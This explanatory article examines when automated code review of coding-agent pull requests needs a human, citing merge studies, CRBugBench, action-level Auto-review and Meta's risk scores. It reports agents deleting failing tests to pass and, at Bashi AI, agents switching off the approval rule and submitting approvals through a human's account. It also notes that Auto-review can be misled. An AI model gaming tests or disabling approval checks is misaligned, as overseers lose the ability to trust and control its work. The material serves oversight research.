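# Deciding When Automated Review of Coding Agents' Work Needs a Human

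## What does it mean for automated review to involve a human?

Code review means having someone other than the author examine a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Until recently, both the author and the reviewer were people. Now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. The reviewer can also be an AI system, called an automated reviewer, which reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. A team that uses both must decide which changes can go through on automated review alone and which ones a person has to see. Escalation means sending a change to a person instead of letting the automated review settle it, and an escalation policy is the rule or model that selects which changes to send.

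The question is pressing because coding agents propose so many changes. Developers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, sets of edits that stay separate from the main code until the project accepts them. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) counted 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on the hosting service GitHub by 22 June 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 of them within two months of its release. One developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, compared with 176 in three years without an agent.

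The growth has since gone much further at Anthropic, which reported merging about 2,500 changes a day into its main shared codebase in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure is a peak. Anthropic's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 merges per weekday early in the month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times May's average. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine for a human reviewer. At that pace, reviewing 17,000 changes a day would take about 350 people working full time. Automated review has grown too. Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer, has completed more than 60 million reviews, and its use grew tenfold in under a year.

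### The path of a pull request

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an accounting service lists a customer's invoices twenty to a page, and customers with exactly forty invoices see an empty third page. The program calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of invoices by twenty, rounding down and adding one. A developer describes the fault to a coding agent, which changes the formula to divide by twenty and round up. Forty invoices now give two pages, but a customer with no invoices gets zero pages instead of one and will see an error message on opening the list.

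Checking can begin before the agent submits anything. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before a pull request opens, the agent runs the tests and a second agent reads the changed lines. After it opens, the team's servers build the program and run the required tests, a stage called continuous integration, and a failure blocks the merge. Tests catch only the errors they cover, so if nobody wrote one for a customer with no invoices, the faulty formula passes. GitHub also warns reviewers that some agents get past a failing test by removing it, so a pass is weak evidence when the change touches the tests.

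Next the automated reviewer reads the change. How much its verdict counts depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Code Review* comments on the lines where it finds a fault and grades each comment by severity, but it neither approves nor blocks the pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026), administrators may authorize Copilot to approve changes, though this option is off by default. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready for approval. In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) urges teams to distinguish this opinion from an approval, because the opinion does not affect whether the change may merge, while an approval, if enabled, counts toward the number the project requires.

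Suppose the automated reviewer asks for one more test, of a customer with a single invoice, and the agent adds it. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) reports that an agent on the Claude Code team commonly does such follow-up work after a failed check, a reviewer's comment or a conflict with somebody else's newer change. Each revision can make it unclear which version anybody approved. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In under three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals there, on a quarter of the pull requests, because the code had changed after approval.

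Once a change has the required approvals, it can be merged into the main code. If no human has reviewed the change, this is an unattended merge. Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging, and 6.9% were still open when the researchers collected their data.

After merging a change, the Claude Code team puts it behind a switch that can turn it off quickly, has Anthropic's own staff use it first, and then releases it gradually to users. Suppose the accounting service has no such steps. The page fails when new customers open their empty lists, and complaints arrive. This is a production incident, a failure in the running service that somebody traces to a change. The developer reverts the change, which means undoing it after the merge, and the harmless blank third page comes back. The logs record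 the merge, the incident and the revert alongside the outcomes of the agent's earlier changes, and these logged outcomes make up the agent's track record.

### Reading, approving and answering for a change

A person could have been involved in this story in several ways. Someone could have read the new formula and asked what happens at zero. Someone could have approved the merge based on the passing tests and the automated verdict, without reading the formula. Someone also has to answer for the result, which means explaining the failure and making sure it is repaired. When people wrote the code, a colleague would normally read and approve it in one sitting, so it was easy to treat reading and approving as the same act, but with agents the two become separate.

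Bashi AI is the best-documented case. Its three engineers merged 786 pull requests in twelve weeks of 2026, most of them with an agent's involvement, while preparing for a security audit. From 3 October they enforced a rule that every change to the main code must pass tests and be approved from an account other than the author's. By mid-October, 263 changes had merged under that rule, excluding routine updates by a bot, and all of them complied. For 71 of the 263, or 27%, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decision, and others Manji had left to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which, so an auditor could not tell whether a human had looked at any given one of the 71 changes.

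The other 192 merges rested on the two engineers' approvals, which don't prove that anyone read the changes either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changed lines, run the tests and draft the review, while the engineer checks their findings and decides whether to block the change. This does involve a human, but only in judging what the agents found. If the agents overlooked the customer with no invoices, the engineer might well overlook it too. Both engineers said that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values (zero invoices is a boundary value). According to GitHub's guide, human reviewers are similarly valuable for the context they know, such as past incidents and operating constraints that nobody wrote into the code.

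A reviewer's sound judgment can also fail to affect what gets merged. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone first correct a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the correction.

Human review is therefore hard to count. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research in which human involvement in agents' pull requests often meant steering the agent, without independently examining the code. A person who types "fix the failing test" leaves a human comment in the data but may not have read any of the code. Counts can also miss reviews, because project maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out.

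Of the ways a human can be involved, being accountable for a change requires the least contact with it. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including AI-written code, and that responsibility means understanding what the code does. That is hard for a developer who submits fifty changes a day. The Claude Code team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and that human can be the author, so many changes would have an owner but no independent human reader. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with the change and which check is the right one to catch it. They are surely right about the invoice list, because a test with zero invoices takes less effort and is more reliable than a tired reader. They also acknowledge that review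 spreads knowledge of the code through the team, a benefit that an escalation policy based only on defects will neglect.

### Before the merge, after it, or during the work

Human review before the merge can keep a fault out of the main code, but review after the merge can only limit the damage. Later review therefore suits changes that a team can undo quickly and completely, such as the one to the invoice list, but not a change that deletes customers' records.

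Teams under pressure slip from approving changes before they are merged to approving them afterwards. For five days before 3 October, during urgent security repairs, agents at Bashi AI repeatedly switched off the approval rule to let individual changes through. Of the 59 merges in those days, 18 had no approval beforehand; 14 of these received one later and 4 never did. A simple count of approved changes would include those 14, although their approvals came too late to stop the merges.

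Before a coding agent has a finished change to review, it also runs programs, downloads components and contacts other machines. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI released in April 2026 to approve or deny individual actions like these. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit inside one designated folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else. Users tire of giving permission, and some approve commands they do not understand or turn the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve each request by weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's restrictions stay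 the same.

An illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use covers 10,000 actions. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

These figures measure how rarely the system interrupts people, not how much danger it stops. In artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that overstepped the agent's task, such as weakening security settings. Testers who tried to mislead it sometimes succeeded, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intent.

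Approving an agent's actions does not replace reviewing the resulting code change, or vice versa. Auto-review would have had nothing to examine in the invoice case, because the agent wrote its faulty formula inside its own folder. An agent could also send a password to a stranger's server while producing a flawless pull request, and a reviewer who saw only the finished code would not know. In an earlier post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) class automated code review as a monitor of output that complements the monitoring of actions.

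### The decision and its four inputs

For finished changes, the decision is whether a person should look at a change, given an automated verdict on it and a history of earlier changes. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) called for research on models that would make this decision from review outcomes and past agent performance. Some companies already have working methods. The Claude Code team, for example, uses a classifier that assigns zero, one or two human reviewers to each change. Any method has to draw on four inputs.

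Whether a change needs a human reviewer depends partly on its risk, meaning how likely it is to cause harm and how much. A model can estimate the likelihood before the merge as a risk score, and a team can then escalate every change that scores above a threshold. The quality of the automated reviewer also matters because its verdict is only evidence. An approval is strong evidence when the reviewer misses only one serious fault in a hundred, and worthless when it approves every change it reads. The agent's track record suggests what to expect from its latest work before anyone has read it, provided that the agent and its tasks have stayed much the same.

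The fourth input is the time people lose with and without human review. Review takes a person's time and delays other work while the change waits, but Wang and colleagues rightly count the hours that people spend repairing bad code as well as the hours they spend reviewing it. A lower revert rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts to deal with. Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team's merges more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have had a fifth more reverts to deal with.

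Any sensible policy would probably allow the invoice list change without human review, even with its fault, because the fault only causes an error message and the change can be quickly reverted. Suppose the same agent makes an equally small edit to the formula for what each customer owes, and the same automated reviewer approves it. The track record is the same, and a person would need the same few minutes to read the edit. But a mistake would send out wrong bills, which reverting the edit would not recall.

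## What evidence led researchers to ask for new decision models?

In April 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues presented a short paper, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, at a conference on mining software repositories. They tested an industry claim that automated reviewers can manage 80% of pull requests without human involvement, and they ended the paper by asking for new decision models.

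One source of that figure is Qodo's *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025), a report by a company that sells an automated reviewer. Qodo's claim is narrower. It says that 80% of pull requests had no human comment or review when an AI review tool was switched on. This doesn't show whether those changes needed human review. The 80% figure is also not obviously high, since Li and colleagues found no recorded review of any kind, human or automated, on 75.3% of human-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects in 2025.

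### The pull requests and the five groups

Chowdhury and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset built by searching GitHub for traces of coding agents, such as a branch name starting with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe an edition with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. The dataset also includes comments, review verdicts and event histories for 33,596 of these pull requests, all from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

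The study starts from 19,450 inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of a change. (Its abstract calls them pull requests, but Li and colleagues list them as comments.) Grouping the comments by pull request and excluding bots that only handle builds and similar routine tasks left 3,109, less than a tenth of the 33,596 pull requests.

Chowdhury and colleagues then sorted the pull requests by who had commented and by the firmest verdict in those reviews. For 2,456 of them, the reviews contained only comments and no verdict. Every pull request with only automated reviewers was in this group, so the comparison covers only this group. The last column below shows the merge rate excluding pull requests that were still open.

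| Who left inline comments | Total | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 127 (45.20%) | 98 (34.88%) | 56 (19.93%) | 56.4% |
| Both, more automated reviewers than people | 117 | 74 (63.25%) | 17 (14.53%) | 26 (22.22%) | 81.3% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 604 | 369 (61.09%) | 128 (21.19%) | 107 (17.72%) | 74.2% |
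| Both, more people than automated reviewers | 278 | 189 (67.99%) | 41 (14.75%) | 48 (17.27%) | 82.2% |
| People only | 1,176 | 804 (68.37%) | 254 (21.60%) | 118 (10.03%) | 76.0% |

The main result is that the merge rates in the top and bottom rows differ by 23.17 percentage points. The automated-only group also had a higher share of abandoned pull requests (those closed without merging), at 34.88% against 21.60%. A chi-squared test, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce if the groups did not differ, gave 83.03 with 8 degrees of freedom (p < 0.001). The test treats every pull request as independent, but pull requests in one project share maintainers and habits, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Even so, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

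Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should assist people, not replace them. The results for mixed groups fit that advice better than the main comparison does. When people and automated reviewers both commented and one side outnumbered the other, about 15% of pull requests were abandoned, a smaller share than when only people commented.

### The signal ratio

To explain the low merge rate, the researchers looked at what the automated reviewers had written on the 98 closed pull requests in the automated-only group. They counted comments in two tiers. The first covers critical problems, such as crashes, compilation failures, changes that break other programs and security vulnerabilities. The second covers problems of architecture, performance and maintainability. Everything else is noise, and the score for a pull request is

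signal ratio = (first-tier comments + second-tier comments) ÷ all comments.

If an automated reviewer leaves five comments, one about a crash, one about slow code and three about naming, the ratio counts the first two and is 2/5, or 40%. Of the 98 pull requests, 59 (60.2%) had ratios between 0 and 30%, 14 between 31 and 59%, 7 between 60 and 79%, and 18 of 80% or more. Twelve of the thirteen automated reviewers averaged below 60%. The researchers took this as confirmation that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment.

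That conclusion requires a comparison with the 127 automated-only pull requests that merged, but the researchers never calculated the ratio for those. If 60% of them also scored below 30%, noise would not explain which changes fail.

The ratio is also an odd measure of a reviewer, because it depends on the code. A sound change contains nothing serious to report, so a reviewer that makes one small suggestion about it scores zero. The method can also miss useful comments, because the researchers checked only those that matched a keyword search. The comment "A customer with no invoices now gets zero pages" would have pointed out the fault in the invoice list, but it contains no obvious word for a crash or a security hole. Two researchers agreed well on how to classify comments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but that agreement doesn't cover comments the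 keywords missed.

Several of the thirteen reviewers are security scanners. The most frequent, GitHub's Advanced Security bot, commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests, and Li and colleagues class it as rule-based, not AI. It averaged 27.62%, although security vulnerabilities belong in the top tier. Either most of its warnings were trivial or the keywords missed serious ones. The only reviewer above 60% was a version of the Semgrep scanner that had handled a single pull request, which is weak evidence for the paper's advice to prefer specialised tools.

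Even the 60% mark has a weak basis. It comes from a blog post, Xu's *Drowning in AI Code Review Noise?* (2025), which promotes an automated reviewer called LlamaPReview. Xu calls a tool good above 60% and great above 80%, and credits LlamaPReview with 61% for 7 serious findings among 18 comments. But 7 out of 18 is 39%, which is below Xu's mark for a good tool.

### What the paper proposed

Chowdhury and colleagues end by calling for three kinds of research. The first would measure how much useful content automated comments contain, beyond whether the pull request merged. The second would study reviewers' effort, so that designers can build automated reviewers that burden people less. The third would develop models for deciding when to escalate a review to a human.

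Chowdhury and colleagues give this last proposal one sentence, without specifying what the model should predict or how anyone would train it. The "agent" in "past agent performance" could mean either the coding agent that wrote the change or the automated reviewer, which the paper calls a code review agent. A usable model would probably need the record of both. In the first AIDev paper, Li and colleagues had already asked for triage systems that go beyond fixed rules and weigh a change's complexity, its risk and the availability of reviewers. Chowdhury and colleagues put more emphasis on learning from what happened before.

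### Other explanations for the gap

Nobody assigned reviewers to these pull requests at random, so the groups may have differed before any review began. One likely difference is the coding agent. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that merge rates in the same 33,596 pull requests ranged from 43.04% for Copilot to 82.59% for Codex. Copilot's pull requests also tend to be reviewed by Copilot's own automated reviewer, which wrote 91.0% of their bot reviews in the first AIDev paper. A group containing only Copilot's pull requests would have an average merge rate of about 43%, close to the 45.20% in the automated-only row. Chowdhury and colleagues do not separate their groups by coding agent, so the size of this effect is unknown.

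The labels "automated only" and "people only" are also imprecise, because they are based on inline comments. A change that a maintainer read without commenting counts as automated only. The person in the people-only group may be the developer who set the agent to work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the author was the only human in the review in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and only about a quarter involved any other person. Comments that only steer an agent also count, and they made up 25.92% of the human review comments on agents' pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

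People also choose where to spend their attention. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, and they suggest that reviewers put effort into changes that already look viable. If so, changes attract human comments because they are promising, rather than succeeding because of the comments. But there is also some evidence that the comments help. In 32 of the 60 pull requests that Nachuma and Zibran read closely, reviewers gave concrete feedback that the agent acted on, and 30 of those 32 merged. Human review probably does rescue some changes, but the table doesn't show how many.

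Raw merge rates are weak evidence that automated review is harmful. Across all 33,596 pull requests, most of which had no inline comments, 71.5% were merged, compared with 68.37% of those where only people commented. By the same reasoning, human comments would seem slightly harmful too. More plausibly, people comment when there is something to discuss and merge easy changes without commenting.

A low merge rate could mean that the review worked, because automated reviewers found real faults and developers dropped those changes. It could also mean that nobody was watching the repository. The share of pull requests still open points towards neglect, since it was 19.93% with automated reviewers alone and 10.03% with people alone. Someone has to read the individual cases to tell rightly dropped changes from neglected ones.

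### What a rejection records

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 717 pull requests by coding agents. They started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset, all from repositories with at least 500 stars, and removed 1,249 that had no human comments. They drew 353 rejected and 364 merged cases from the remaining 9,799. Two people independently examined each case's comments, test results and later edits.

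Only 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as broken tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had causes in the workflow, such as a duplicate change or a pull request opened only as a test. The inspectors found no visible reason for the remaining 117 (33.1%), even though they had excluded pull requests without human comments, so the reasons for Chowdhury's 98 closures may be even harder to determine.

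Other studies found the same pattern in different samples. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests, including ones that no person had commented on. They found 228 that closed without meaningful human interaction, 142 duplicates and 99 with failing builds or tests. Reviewers had called the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests in Watanabe, Li and colleagues' *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 59 closed with no explanation, and developers had opened five just to trigger automated checks.

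Some fixes are rejected without anyone judging them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 17.3% of the rejected fixes it examined to automatic closure after inactivity. Others failed because the agent's provider had a fault or the user had reached a request limit. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a pull request that closed after the coding agent Devin commented that it was closing the change for inactivity.

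These differences can change which agent looks better. Among the 9,799 pull requests that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, 46% of Devin's and 29% of Codex's were rejected, so Codex looks much better when agents are judged by merges. But the inspectors found a clear agent failure in 24.2% of Devin's rejections and 47.8% of Codex's. Multiplying the figures gives a rough rate of clear failure of 11% for Devin and 14% for Codex, which puts Devin ahead. If every rejection without a recorded reason was also a failure, the rates become about 25% and 24%, so the ranking depends on how those rejections are counted.

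### What a merge records

Merges are easier to interpret than rejections, but they too are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. Peralta and colleagues found that in 56 of the 364 merged cases (15.4%), a person had either given feedback that the agent acted on or made corrections directly. Labeling these cases simply as merged gives the agent credit for that person's work. Almost all of them came from Copilot and Devin. Of Codex's 167 merged pull requests, 165 had no visible feedback or correction, which could be because the code was better or because the projects checked it less.

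In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents claimed would make software faster, and tested the claims by re-running 30 of the changes that had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Speed is unusually hard to judge by reading code, so these proportions won't hold for changes in general.

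Merging still gave some indication that a change worked, because only 6 of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to re-run performed as claimed. But they chose and tested the merged and rejected samples differently, so the comparison is rough. The project's habits predicted merging better than the coded content of the change did. Acceptance rose from 33% in the repositories least inclined to merge agents' other pull requests to 84% in those most inclined.

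Some faults appear only after code is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's. The information available at the time of merging, such as size and review activity, was hardly any help in predicting which ones would need fixing.

### Training a model on review outcomes

A model trained to predict whether changes get merged will learn which changes projects tend to accept. It would escalate changes that resemble duplicates, expired pull requests and test submissions, which mostly waste a reviewer's time. It would pass changes in projects that readily merge agents' work, including projects where nobody checks it. The faulty invoice change would count as a success in the training data because it was merged before any customer complained.

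Such a model would be better if it separated these outcomes. A duplicate shouldn't count against an agent's code, and a failing test can stop a change without human review. Peralta and colleagues recommend representing uncertainty explicitly when the reason for a decision is missing, so an unexplained closure should be recorded as unexplained, not as a failure. Later fixes, reverts and production incidents are closer to the harm that an escalation policy is meant to prevent. AIDev can supply some of these from public histories, but it doesn't include companies' private incident records. No dataset can show what a reviewer would have found in a change that nobody reviewed.

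The most direct evidence that a change needed a person is that a person improved it before the merge, but these improvements need to be graded by severity. In the 56 merges where Peralta and colleagues saw a human contribution, people commonly supplied missing tests, repaired build settings or enforced the project's conventions, and less often corrected the code's main function. A model that treated all 56 alike would learn to request human review for missing tests as readily as for billing errors.

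## Which code changes are most likely to need a human?

To pick out the changes a person should see, researchers use models that predict whether the automated reviewer will miss a fault, whether the change will cause a production incident, or whether it will take up a lot of reviewers' time. These predictions can differ for the same change, although they are easy to confuse because large, tangled changes tend to do badly on all three. For example, renaming a function in a thousand places can take an afternoon to review and harm nobody, while a one-line edit to a billing formula takes a minute to read and can cause wrong bills to go out for a week.

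### Faults that the automated reviewer misses

The most detailed evidence on missed faults comes from CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks that Yang, He and colleagues published in October 2026 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* Most earlier benchmarks compared automated comments with those of human reviewers, so an automated reviewer could lose marks for finding a real fault that people had overlooked. CRBugBench instead tests whether a reviewer finds a particular fault that people confirmed and fixed.

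The researchers took 1,000 tasks from 98 GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the fault before the merge and the author had then fixed it. In the other half, the fault had got past review. The researchers found these faults by tracing the lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the change that had last touched them. This method, known as SZZ, can wrongly identify a change that only tidied the code, so a language model checked whether each identified change had introduced the fault. The researchers then inspected 40 faults by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material available to a reviewer.

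In each task, the automated reviewer receives a copy of the project from that time, along with the pull request's title, description and edits. Nobody tells it that there is a fault. It can explore the project and run code before it lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models from different companies then vote on whether a finding matches the known fault. On a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human judgments (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89).

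The best model in the test, Claude Opus 5, included the known fault among its top five findings in 71.9% of the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. On average, its reviews cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes.

Much of this improvement came from longer lists of findings. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, while Opus 4.6 wrote about two. If only the top finding counts, the two models score 42% and 36%, and the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6. Longer lists catch more faults but probably also contain more false alarms. CRBugBench doesn't measure how many, because every task contains a fault and the scoring ignores any finding that doesn't match it, so false alarms don't lower a reviewer's score.

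Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models report errors in correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If a team sends a change to a person whenever the automated reviewer objects, the team's workload depends on how often the reviewer objects to sound changes. CRBugBench measures missed bugs but not these false alarms.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 22.8% of the faults there were visible in the edit itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this difference explains just a fifth of the gap in performance. Yang and colleagues suggest that private code also requires knowledge that the models never saw in training. The public scores may be inflated because the models may have trained on those projects, which are popular and have some bug fixes that have been online for a decade.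 A company's results will probably be closer to the private ones.

The researchers used logistic regression to find out which faults are hard to detect. This model estimates how each recorded property changes the odds of detection while the others stay the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 70% chance of detection means odds of 7 to 3. An odds ratio is the number by which a property multiplies those odds, so a ratio below 1 makes detection less likely. The last column below shows how each ratio would change the reviewer's chance of finding a fault if that chance were otherwise 70%.

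| Property | Odds ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.591 | 58% |
| More kinds of content in one change, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 65% |
| Change is a bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| Fault affects usability, compared with basic function | 0.454 | 51% |
| Fault is severe | 1.906 | 82% |
| Fault is visible in the edit | 2.621 | 86% |

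The programming language and overall project size made no clear difference. The result for bug fixes is more surprising, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it arises because reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. The invoice change would be a typical case, because rounding up removes the empty third page but introduces a fault that appears only for customers with no invoices.

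The bottom three rows describe the fault, which nobody knows about when deciding whether to escalate. This makes the largest effect in the table the hardest to use. A team can measure the size of a change before review, but it cannot tell whether an undiscovered fault is visible in the edit. At best, it can check how many past faults in the same part of the code required knowledge from elsewhere.

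Automated reviewers usually look in the right place but often fail to identify the fault. Across six leading models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and wrote a finding about it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the fault in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both asserted the intended behavior. A coding agent that confidently describes what its change was supposed to do could mislead an automated reviewer in the same way.

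Yang and colleagues report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the public faults. This figure follows mostly from how they built the benchmark. Half of the tasks come from faults that human reviewers caught, so people count as catching 50%, and Opus 5 adds 64.2% of the other half, which reviewers missed. The total would be different in a project with more careful or more careless reviewers. The benchmark also leaves out faults that nobody has found.

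People were relatively better than the models at catching maintainability problems (an odds ratio of 2.702) and relatively worse at catching severe faults (0.450). This counts against the common intuition that people should look for severe faults and leave maintainability to the models.

These percentages will soon be out of date, since the newest model in the test is from July 2026. The pattern of hard and easy changes may last longer, but it also varies between models. Opus 5's lead over the other models was largest on new features and bug fixes, and much smaller on refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). A team that tunes its escalation policy to one model's weaknesses should retest the policy when it switches models.

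### When the same model writes and reviews

The tasks in CRBugBench go back to 2015, so people must have written much of the code. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model reviews its own work. A model that fails to account for customers with no invoices when writing a formula may miss the same error when reviewing it. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the kinds of vulnerability it tends to produce.

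AI products often review pull requests written by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports 248,641 pull requests that an AI product wrote and an AI product reviewed. In 208,145 of them, a product reviewed its own work. Four products had enough reviews of both their own and other products' pull requests to compare. Three of the four left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests.

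That does not look like leniency, but a small number of heavily commented pull requests produced most of the difference, and the changes themselves may have differed. Comment counts also don't show how many faults the reviewer missed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they cannot assess shared blind spots because their data don't identify the underlying models or the actual faults.

Other evidence is indirect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which the errors of tests written by language models clustered tightly, while human errors were spread widely. It also notes that none of the papers it cites tested an ordinary write-then-review arrangement for shared failures. Two later experiments come closer to testing this.

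In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and then either the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final version, without running any code. Without review, Codex solved 71.6% of the problems. This rose to 84.5% when Codex reviewed its own programs and to 89.7% when Claude reviewed them.

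The apparent advantage of a second model disappeared when the roles were reversed and Codex reviewed Claude's programs. Claude solved 91.4% of the tasks on its own, and its own review left that figure unchanged. Codex's review lowered it to 82.8%, because Codex repaired three of Claude's programs and broke thirteen. If shared blind spots were the main problem, Codex should have repaired more of Claude's ten failed programs than Claude did, but each repaired three. Ten failures are too few to be conclusive, but the reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence from the writer.

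Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviews of 30 pieces of code and technical writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, not from mixing models. Planted errors are also a poor test of the worry that a model is most likely to overlook its own mistakes, because they are not necessarily mistakes the model would make.

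In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues compared three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol with combined reviews from three different models. The single-model combination found 68.0% of the faults that people had caught and 53.6% of those they had missed. The mixed combination found 66.8% and 52.8%, so using different models brought no benefit.

A coding agent and its reviewer could plausibly share blind spots, especially for security flaws, but nobody has measured how much this adds to the risk of merging a change without human review. On this evidence, a team should choose the reviewer that misses the fewest faults in the team's code, even if the same company made the coding agent. The team has little reason yet to send a change to a human just because the same model wrote and reviewed it.

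### Changes that cause incidents

Many missed faults never cause harm, so a second group of models predicts harm directly rather than what a reviewer would find. The best-documented is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff (Meta's word for a pull request) is to cause a production incident.

The score originated in code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when Meta stopped most changes to avoid failures. To narrow the freezes, experts listed the most important files, and Meta held back only changes to those files. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked this method against past incidents. The experts' lists would have flagged 27.3% of all changes, including 38% of the changes that caused incidents. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 27.3%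 of the incident-causing changes. With the same number of flags, a statistical model of each file's risk caught 56%, and a model of the whole change caught 60.8%.

Both models were logistic regressions, like the one in the CRBugBench analysis, but they predicted incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version. Its dozen or so features include the number of files in the change, how much of each file it rewrites, the complexity of those files, and the author's experience. They also include whether the code belongs to a critical service and whether its file or folder has been involved in an earlier incident. None of the features describes what the edit does, so the regression may flag a change that only adds a comment because of the file's history, even though such a change cannot cause an incident.

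A language model can estimate the risk of a code change by reading it. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained them further, to label past changes 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. The models saw each change's title, test plan and code, and the probability they assigned to the label 1 was the change's risk score. The training period contained 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. The test used 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents. The best model was iDiffLlama-13B, a fairly small one that Meta had already trained on its own history of code changes.

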